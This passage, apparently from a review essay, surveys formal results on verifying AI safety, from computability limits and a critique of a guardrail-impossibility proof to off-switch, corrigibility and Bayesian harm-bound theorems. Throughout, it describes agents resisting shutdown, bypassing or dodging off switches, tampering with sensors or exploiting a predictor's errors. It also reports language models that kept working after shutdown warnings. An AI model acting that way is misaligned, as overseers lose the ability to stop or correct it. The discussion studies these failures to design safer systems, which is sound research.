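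Their simplest example starts with a fair coin. If it lands heads, the model picks at random from a list of all fractions between 0 and 1. If it lands tails, the model picks a real number uniformly between 0 and 1, which is irrational with probability 1. Given the number, the system should be certain of heads if it is a fraction and certain of tails otherwise. But a program has to answer after reading finitely many digits, and any finite string of digits is the start of both fractions and irrational numbers.

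The posterior in this example jumps between 0 and 1 everywhere. In the paper's main example, the posterior varies continuously at almost every data value, but no program can compute it. The proof uses the halting problem, which is the task of deciding whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

The model picks a random number $N$, which selects a program from a list of all programs. It then generates a number $X$ between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. Each digit is a fair coin toss, except that if program $N$ stops at step $k$, digit $k$ is 0 with probability 2/3. Sampling is easy because generating digit $k$ only requires running program $N$ for $k$ steps.

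Now suppose the system sees $X=x$ and wants the posterior for $N$. The likelihood of $x$ under program $n$ is 1 if the program never stops. If it does stop, the likelihood is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on one digit of $x$. The denominator $P(D)$ sums these likelihoods over all programs, weighted by a prior that shrinks by a factor of 5 from each program to the next. This gives

$$\tfrac{15}{4}\,P(D)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{a_n}{5^n},\qquad a_n=\begin{cases}3 & \text{if program } n \text{ never stops}\\ 2\text{ or }4 & \text{if it stops}\end{cases}$$

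The numbers $a_n$ are the digits of the left-hand side in base 5. A program that could compute the posterior could also compute $P(D)$, read off the digits and solve the halting problem. Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can compute the posterior on any set of data values with total probability above 5/6. Mathlib's definition of the posterior still applies to this model, so one could prove theorems in Lean about a posterior that no program can compute.

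The difficulty disappears if the system receives only the first 20 digits of $X$. It then has to determine only which programs stop within 20 steps, which it can do by running them. There are infinitely many programs, but the prior shrinks so quickly that a finite number of them is enough for any required accuracy. More generally, Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning is computable when the data are discrete, when a program can compute the likelihood formula, or when each measurement includes suitable independent noise. Digital sensors produce discrete data, so in practice the amount of computation required is the more serious obstacle. The theorem does rule out a single inference program that works for every model with continuous data.

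### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that the theorem covers what a program does, not how its code is written. An algorithm can still check some properties of the code, such as its number of lines.

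Consider programs that take a prior, a table of likelihoods and a list of observations, and return credences. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it always updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose one could. To find out whether some program M stops, we could write a new program that first runs M and then returns the exact posterior. The new program always updates correctly if M stops, and never returns anything if M runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore tell us whether M stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

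The new program fails only by never answering, and requiring AI systems to always halt would rule out that failure. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends this requirement and argues that it makes other properties decidable. That is true if inputs have a maximum length, but without one, whether a program updates correctly can still be undecidable. Suppose the new program is changed to run M for only as many steps as there are observations. It returns the prior unchanged if M has stopped by then, and the exact posterior otherwise. This program always answers, but it updates correctly on every list of observations only if M never stops.

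Shutdown depends on what a system does while it runs, which Rice's theorem does not strictly cover. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, give a similar argument for such cases. They run M first and then a program that does something forbidden, so the violation happens only if M stops. (The section on shutdown theorems covers a related result about modified agents.)

### Proving one program at a time

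None of these arguments shows that a particular program is impossible to verify. As Kang and Kim point out, no procedure can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but mathematicians still prove theorems. Certigrad's developers wrote their program with a proof in mind, so they did not need a method for checking all programs.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start and remains true after every step. For example, a program that updates on coin tosses one at a time could have the invariant that the number stored for each hypothesis equals its prior times the probability of the tosses so far under that hypothesis. Before any tosses, the stored numbers are the priors, so the invariant holds. After each toss, the program multiplies each number by the corresponding likelihood, which preserves the invariant.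 Dividing the numbers by their total therefore gives the posterior for any sequence of tosses.

Kang and Kim use two terms from computability theory to explain the difference between testing and proof. "The program is correct on every input" is a Π1 statement, which one counterexample refutes but no finite number of successful tests establishes. "There is a proof that the program is correct on every input" is a Σ1 statement, which a single such proof establishes. Searching for a proof therefore makes sense, though the search may never end.

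Better AI does not remove this limit. Suppose an AI proposes proofs, a checker tests them, and the search stops after some computable number of attempts. Kang and Kim prove that, however good the AI is, the search will fail on infinitely many statements that have proofs. A better AI still finds more proofs in the same number of attempts, which is very useful to someone verifying a particular program.

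Designers can also choose systems whose properties are easy to prove. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from verified parts, or adding a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. Their example is a filter that forces a network's output to lie between 0 and 1. Similarly, dividing positive scores by their total guarantees coherent answers, even if an arbitrarily general AI produced the scores. Such guarantees are a problem for Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that nobody can certify the safety of a sufficiently general system.

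However, a filter works only for properties it can check. To enforce correct conditioning, it would have to compute the posterior itself, and then the network would be unnecessary. To enforce calibration, it would need data on how often the predicted events happen.

Questions about the outputs of a trained network with fixed weights, finite precision and bounded input are decidable in principle, because one could run the network on every input. With $L$ bits of input, that takes $2^L$ runs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so checking every input would take about 10²³⁶ runs. Faster methods exist, but the general problem is NP-complete for common networks, as a later section explains.

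The same reasoning applies to a whole computer, since $n$ bits of memory have at most $2^n$ states. But it works only for one finite system at a time. Gumbau Mezquita cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can eventually confirm every logical statement that holds in all finite structures, however large. The proof uses a statement that describes a complete run of a program M, ending with M stopping. If M never stops, no finite structure fits the description. A procedure that could confirm this in every such case would solve the halting problem.

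### Incompleteness and the NIST proof

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that includes basic arithmetic, leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. Such axioms also cannot prove their own consistency. Therefore, for any such set of axioms, some programs meet their specification but the axioms cannot prove that they do.

Suppose a program that receives $t$ observations begins by searching the first $t$ proofs from the axioms for a contradiction. If it finds one, it returns the prior unchanged, and otherwise it returns the exact posterior. If the axioms are consistent, the program always updates correctly. But no proof from the axioms can show this, because it would also prove the axioms consistent. A programmer could delete the search, which would leave the outputs the same and make correctness easy to prove, so incompleteness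 matters much less to people who can choose which program to verify.

On 9 June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof, based on Gödel's work, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests, and adversarial prompts are requests designed to get past them. The paper behind the announcement, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), models guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The main theorem, which assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length, shows that for any such checker there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that the checker cannot verify.

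That truth has the form "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer and infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true of some blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for $n$ = 1 million. A program could search through blocked prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof of the statement for some prompt $x$, then output $x$. Writing down $n$ takes 20 bits, so if the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the program outputs $x$ using 10,020 bits. This contradicts the statement the checker verified.

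The theorem does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unverifiable truth is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is forbidden. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a simple text search enforces the policy perfectly. The version of the theorem for prompts of limited length is even weaker, because in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, so the checker misses no truth.

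Real policies depend on what a prompt means, which is much harder to check than whether it contains a word. Actual attacks are better evidence that guardrails fail. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. That evidence is enough to support NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update guardrails and limit the damage when they fail. The theorem does not bear directly on coherence, conditioning, calibration or shutdown, because a checker that cannot establish the length of the shortest program for a prompt may still be able to verify that an inference program follows Bayes' rule.

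## Theorems about ideal agents that accept shutdown

No procedure can check every possible program, but theorists can study a simpler ideal agent that holds coherent credences, conditions on evidence and always picks the option with the highest expected value. Most goals give such an agent a reason to resist shutdown because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", but uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason to accept being shut down.

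### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action worth $U$ to the human at once, bypassing the off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

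Suppose the robot has credence 0.6 that the action is worth +10 and credence 0.4 that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows the value of the action and never errs, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

In general, the gain from deferring to a faultless human, compared with the better of the other two options, is

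$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

In the example, the gain is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some credence to the action being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Here, the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive or negative.

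This works only if the human's decision depends on $U$. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, the robot would do better to act, because acting would be worth 2 and deferring only 1.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for a human who picks the wrong option with some probability $e$. In the example, deferring is then worth

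$$0.6\times 10\,(1-e)-0.4\times 10\,e=6-10e$$

This falls to 2, the value of acting, when $e=0.4$. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises this model as artificial, partly because the robot never learns the human's preferences. The paper replaces it with a model in which the human sends the robot a message.

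### Overconfidence

Now suppose the robot has credence 0.99 that the action is worth +10. Acting is worth 9.8, and deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time is worth about 9.4, so the robot acts. It would defer only to a human who erred less than 1% of the time. If it were completely certain, it would defer only to a human who never erred.

The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its credence may be wrong. If only 60% of the actions it rates at 0.99 are good, acting is worth 2 on average and deferring to the same human is worth 5.5, so the robot loses an average of 3.5 each time it bypasses the switch. If the robot were calibrated, 99% of those actions would be good, and acting would be the better choice on average. The case for deference therefore depends on calibration, which neither coherence nor correct conditioning guarantees.

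Designers cannot solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that of the correct posterior. A robot with more uncertainty defers more readily but is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that in some situations a robot should not give its user an off switch, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool.

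Even a well-calibrated robot may have reasons not to defer. Asking may have drawbacks, such as delay. When the robot has credence 0.99, deferring to a faultless human gains it only 0.1, so it will act if the delay would lose it more than that. In the game, the robot can also learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent may not value learning, and that one that does may not be certain it will learn people's actual preferences.

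### Programming errors and a verified shutdown module

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in the agent's reward formula. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to serve a human whose goals it must learn. In Carey's example, the agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and the human recommends a path. In 10% of cases the formula contains a sign error, so the agent believes the risky path is worth either 2 or 54.

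An agent with the error takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so the human loses overall. A shutdown instruction does not help, because the agent treats it only as evidence about whether the path is worth 2 or 54, and it prefers both to shutting down. No instruction can correct the agent's beliefs, because its hypotheses are misspecified.

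Another of Carey's examples shows how a proposed safeguard can fail. Under the safeguard, the agent first does whatever the human suggests, and it starts acting on its own judgement only if its model has predicted those suggestions accurately. If a bug makes the agent treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict the human perfectly, pass the check, and perform the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will never shut down.

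Carey next made the agent shut down automatically when told to, regardless of its own calculations. The human can then recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the agent can find a route on which the shutdown order never reaches it, and the faulty agent has a strong incentive to take such a route.

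Two adjustments to the agent's rewards don't reliably fix this. A large reward for shutting down makes even an agent that works properly shut down, so the agent accomplishes nothing. Designers could instead give the agent a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down. That works if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as being able to use the button's hardware for something else.

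*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea of giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down. The shutdown button would sit behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable AI could break. A less capable AI could not reach the button, so it would do its assigned work as the next best thing. Conitzer acknowledges that people may misjudge how strong to make the barrier, and that the AI might cause major changes in the world before it shuts down.

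Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could rigorously verify. The module should be able to override the agent's actions when it receives a shutdown command. The agent should have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. These properties should hold even if the agent's prior, reward formula or list of actions is badly wrong.

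Whether the override works depends on a short piece of code and its connection to the rest of the system, so a machine-checked proof that it works seems achievable. The agent's incentives are much harder to verify because they depend on everything else in the system, including unnoticed errors. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a system that meets all these requirements, but did not construct one.

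### When the human and the AI know different things

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, an AI has obtained some code that should delete files on a user's computer. The user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but the AI does not. The AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type, but the user does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

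| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. This earns 1 on average. Running legacy code without asking, and asking only about modern code, raises the average to 7/4. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern.

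Although the AI and a perfectly rational user want the same thing here, the best policy has the AI bypass the user half the time. So a proof that an agent does what is best for people would not show that it accepts oversight.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can make every decision without any loss. An AI can therefore always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. When each party knows something the other doesn't, telling the human more can make the AI defer less. In a variant with software versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the user knows only the first digit of the version, the AI always asks before running code. If the user knows the full version number, the best policy has the AI run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. If the AI can report everything it has observed, it can always defer.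 But when it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can reduce deference.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in itself, so that it no longer depends on what the agent believes about the value of acting. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$U_A=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

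- $U_1$, deference, is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
- $U_2$, access to the switch, is 0 if the agent leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
- $U_3$, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$, caution, is 0 if the agent does not change how achievable a set of other goals is, and negative otherwise.
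- $U_5$ is the value of the task, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, with gaps large enough that each term takes strict priority over the ones after it. Suppose $B=10$, the weights are 600, 300, 200, 100 and 1, and $U_4$ is always 0 or −1. Waiting instead of acting raises $U_1$ from −1 to +1, which adds 1,200 to the agent's total utility. The other terms can lower the total by at most 520, so even the robot that was 99% sure its action was good waits. Nayebi's first theorem uses similar comparisons to show that in a single round the best policy is always to wait, preserve the switch, tell no lies, keep side effects as small as possible, and otherwise pursue the task.

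The game's rules ensure that a human's "off" takes effect, so the theorem shows only that the agent will ask. A real system would still need something like Carey's module to make sure that it stops. Deference also does not guarantee a good outcome. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the human ends up with −2 even though the agent behaves perfectly. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi has to assume the vigilance and caution conditions that Carey and Everitt introduced.

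### Learned goals and modified agents

In practice an agent would have to learn these terms from data. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned total over all possible histories, where a history is a full record of what happens in a round. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure, such as acting without approval or lying, is at most

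$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)$$

The $\Delta$s are safety margins that depend on the weights. In the example they are 680, 280 and 80.

Nayebi measures $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ against the true total. A trained agent can aim only at the learned total, so this assumes much of what needs proving. For an agent that maximises the learned total perfectly, the same reasoning gives a bound with $2\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ in the first bracket. If the learned deference term is wrong by up to $\delta$ and everything else is exact, the bound is about $21\delta$ with the example's weights. To guarantee a probability of failure below 1%, $\delta$ must be below about 0.0005, on a scale from −1 to +1. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

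Nayebi's abstract describes the terms as learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error, which is much harder to establish. Suppose the deference term has the wrong sign on one history in a million and is exact on the rest. Its mean-squared error is only 0.000004 if all histories count equally, but its largest error is 2. Rare errors matter because an agent that maximises the learned total will favour histories where that total is too high.

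A further theorem covers several rounds and agents that create copies of themselves, provided that the copies inherit the five terms. It also requires that each round count for less than half as much as the one before, or that designers cap the rewards. The bound on failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. If each round counts for a tenth as much as the one before, going from one round to five multiplies the bound by 11,111. The guarantee of benefit to the human applies only if every round is worth $B$, the most that any round can be worth.

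These results do not protect against an attacker who rewrites the agent's goals. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. The argument is similar to the proof of Rice's theorem.

Checking becomes feasible if the verifier looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. The verifier simulates the agent in its environment many times. Nayebi shows that this can be reasonably fast and need not expose the model's weights or users' data. However, an agent passes the proof's test for safety if its estimated rate of violations is below one quarter, while the theorem defines safety as a rate of zero. An agent that resisted shutdown in one run out of ten would normally pass. A stricter test could require, for example, 30,000 independent runs without a violation, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate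 is below one in 10,000, though not that it is zero.

### Whether a trained network meets the premises

All these theorems assume an agent that pursues a stated objective. Conitzer points out that a language model's behavior depends on its training and any higher-level instructions as well as the goal in its prompt. Training may also produce a system that seems to pursue the right objective in every evaluation but does something else in other situations.

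The off-switch theorem applies to a network only if the network has something that works as a credence that its planned action is harmful. The network must raise that credence when a human objects and choose its actions accordingly. Nothing in an ordinary network's weights is labelled as this credence. Developers can prompt a language model to state a credence, but the stated number may not determine the model's behaviour.

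Nayebi's theorems require the network to maximise the weighted total and its learned terms to be accurate in unusual situations as well as common ones. Nayebi suggests that developers could measure deference in current language models by the probability the model gives to a token that ends its output, and truthfulness by its accuracy on factual questions. According to Nayebi, the measures of truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but agents that use tools for hours will need richer data. None of these measures provides the upper limit on error that the theorems require.

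Other premises are about people. Conitzer notes that deference helps only if people can tell when an AI should stop and are willing to stop it. They may find a complex system hard to judge or not want to give up its benefits.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley asks what preferences an agent must have to leave a shutdown button alone. The agent can make a press more likely, make it less likely, or do nothing. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proves from six assumptions that the agent will prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Five are familiar principles of rational choice, such as the principle that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result, not about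 whether it tampered with the button.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that lacks a preference between stopping sooner and stopping later. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between collecting 5 coins before an early shutdown and 7 coins before a late one will prefer the early shutdown if it offers a sixth coin, and will try to bring it about. Carey's method of exact compensation fails in the same way, because a small benefit is enough to create a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences does not rank the two options, so an extra coin need not make it prefer either one.

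Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer 6 coins to 5 before an early shutdown, and 8 to 7 before a late one, but it would have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Thornley, Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to delay the end of the game. The reward encourages an agent to make each possible game length equally likely and to collect as many coins as it can in the time it has. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

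Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collects 100. An agent that makes both lengths equally likely collects 50.5 on average. It gets a perfect score for usefulness anyway, because the score compares it only with other agents that had the same amount of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary sense of usefulness. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.

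### How hard the problem is

Thorstad argues that researchers have not shown that it's difficult to build competent agents that accept shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The usual argument for this difficulty is that staying on helps with almost any goal. But an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them.

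Thorstad replies similarly to Thornley's theorem, which describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so it may change which outcome the agent prefers. An agent that respects people's wishes may also care whether it tampered with the button after someone asked it to stop, which would contradict Thornley's sixth assumption. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

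Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár, assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. For every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they construct another that opposes it by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. With enough such states, a preference for shutdown becomes arbitrarily unlikely. Thorstad considers the equal-likelihood assumption implausible because trained systems carry over what they learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

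These replies show that the arguments for difficulty are incomplete, but they don't show that the problem is easy. The claim that an agent will treat a shutdown request as evidence of danger relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so it has the same weaknesses. An agent with Carey's sign error would continue despite the request. None of these theorems establishes how often training produces such errors, which is an empirical question. Thorstad reviews tests in which some deployed language models kept working after a warning that they were about to be shut down. Clear instructions to allow shutdown usually, but not always, prevented this.

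## Safety theorems for an AI trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior

The off-switch theorems are about agents that choose actions. Some researchers would rather train a system that only makes predictions, and use its estimates of harm to block dangerous actions by other systems. A safety proof for this plan has to show both that the exact posterior would lead to safe decisions and that the trained network is close to that posterior. Researchers have proved several results about the exact posterior, but very little about how close a trained network comes to it.

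### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-part framework for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a bound on the probability that the system fails to meet it. The framework needs a world model because harm usually depends on more than the system's output. For example, whether a chatbot's medical advice hurts someone depends on facts about the patient.

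The world model has to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty gives each possibility a probability. Under Knightian uncertainty there are no agreed probabilities, so the model can only list what might happen. Suppose a delivery robot's chance of hitting a pedestrian is 0.1% if the pedestrian stops, 0.2% if the pedestrian keeps walking, and 1% if the pedestrian turns back. If these behaviours have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the overall risk is 0.21%. If nobody can defend those probabilities, the verifier has to check each behaviour separately, and the only safe figure to report is the highest, 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people without assigning probabilities to their behaviour, because they doubt that anyone can build an accurate and understandable model of it.

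One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe for $n$ steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, and somebody still has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$. They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. (A British research programme based on similar ideas later changed course, as the section on verification in practice explains.)

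### A cautious estimate of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is about the verifier. It considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct, but nobody knows which. Each theory gives an estimate of an action's risk. If the verifier averages these estimates, low estimates from the other theories may hide the correct theory's prediction of disaster. If it always uses the highest estimate, one far-fetched theory can block every action. The paper's compromise is to weight each estimate by how plausible its theory is.

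The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories can be listed, and that the list includes the true theory $\tau^*$ with a prior above zero. With probability 1, the posterior on the true theory then approaches 1, because each observation, on average, raises the odds of the true theory against any rival, as tosses of the biased coin did in the earlier example.

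The harm bound follows from this. For a proposed action $x$ and data $D$, let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm:

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

After enough data,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tilde\tau,D)$$

Once the true theory has the highest posterior, a rival can have a higher product of posterior and harm probability only if it assigns harm a higher probability. A guardrail can therefore block any action for which $\tilde\tau$ assigns harm too high a probability.

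Here is an example with three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The rule picks B and gives the risk as 0.20. That is a valid upper bound if A or B is true, but if C is true the real risk is 0.90, and a guardrail that blocks only risks above 0.25 would let the action through. The theorem still holds, because its guarantee begins only after enough data. If C is true, more data will raise its posterior, and the rule will switch to C once C's posterior is more than two ninths of B's. The theorem shows that a safe point eventually arrives, but not how to tell whether it has arrived, and an agent could cause a disaster before then.

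### Data that depend on earlier actions

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws. Bengio and colleagues prove a different bound for this case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior on the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. They prove this by showing that the expected next value of 1 divided by the posterior is never greater than its current value. A positive quantity with this property has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. If the true theory has a prior of one third and $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 1/60.

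The guardrail for dependent data ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

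If A, B and C started with equal priors and the designer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 1/60, so the guardrail keeps all three theories and gives the risk as 0.90. This protects people if C is true, but if A is true it blocks an action whose real risk is 1%. With a million equally probable theories, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00000005, and almost any theory that the data had not practically ruled out could block an action. The designer also has to know how small the prior of the true theory might be, without knowing which theory is true.

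Keeping several theories helps when more data can't distinguish between them. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record harm. Their predictions match until someone tampers with the sensors, so no earlier observation can distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail probably keeps both. If the theory about actual harm also classifies tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

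Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game. On each turn, the agent picks one of 10 actions, each with 10 yes-or-no features. An action's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, then updates on the rewards it receives. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous.

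Over 10,000 games, the guardrail with $\alpha$ near 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over the posterior. However, with 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, so it does not cover those intermediate values. At high $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

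Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a risk of up to 10%. A game could last 25 turns, and taking a 10% risk on every turn gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

All these results assume that the true theory is among the hypotheses. If the hypotheses are misspecified, then even if the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth, the bound covers only the harm those theories predict, which may be less than the real harm. The theorems also use the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for a neural network's errors in estimating it, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors.

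### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) study the trained network in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads. They proposed it because they worry that a network trained to imitate human text may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for answers people like may teach it to flatter or manipulate them.

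In the proposal, software would first label every record in the data as either a fact or a communication act. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of programs, and proved statements. Everything else is a communication act, which records only that a source said something at a certain time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward enters the data as something the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025. Whether the Earth really does this becomes an unobserved variable, and the predictor must assign it a probability. A model called the Explainer generates unobserved variables that could account for each record, and for any claim it must include the variable "this claim is true".

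The predictor, $Q$, then learns to estimate $P_n(y\mid x)$, the posterior probability of a statement $y$ in context $x$ given the $n$ records in the data. The loss must be zero when $Q$ equals this posterior and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this requirement but do not give a complete formula for the loss.

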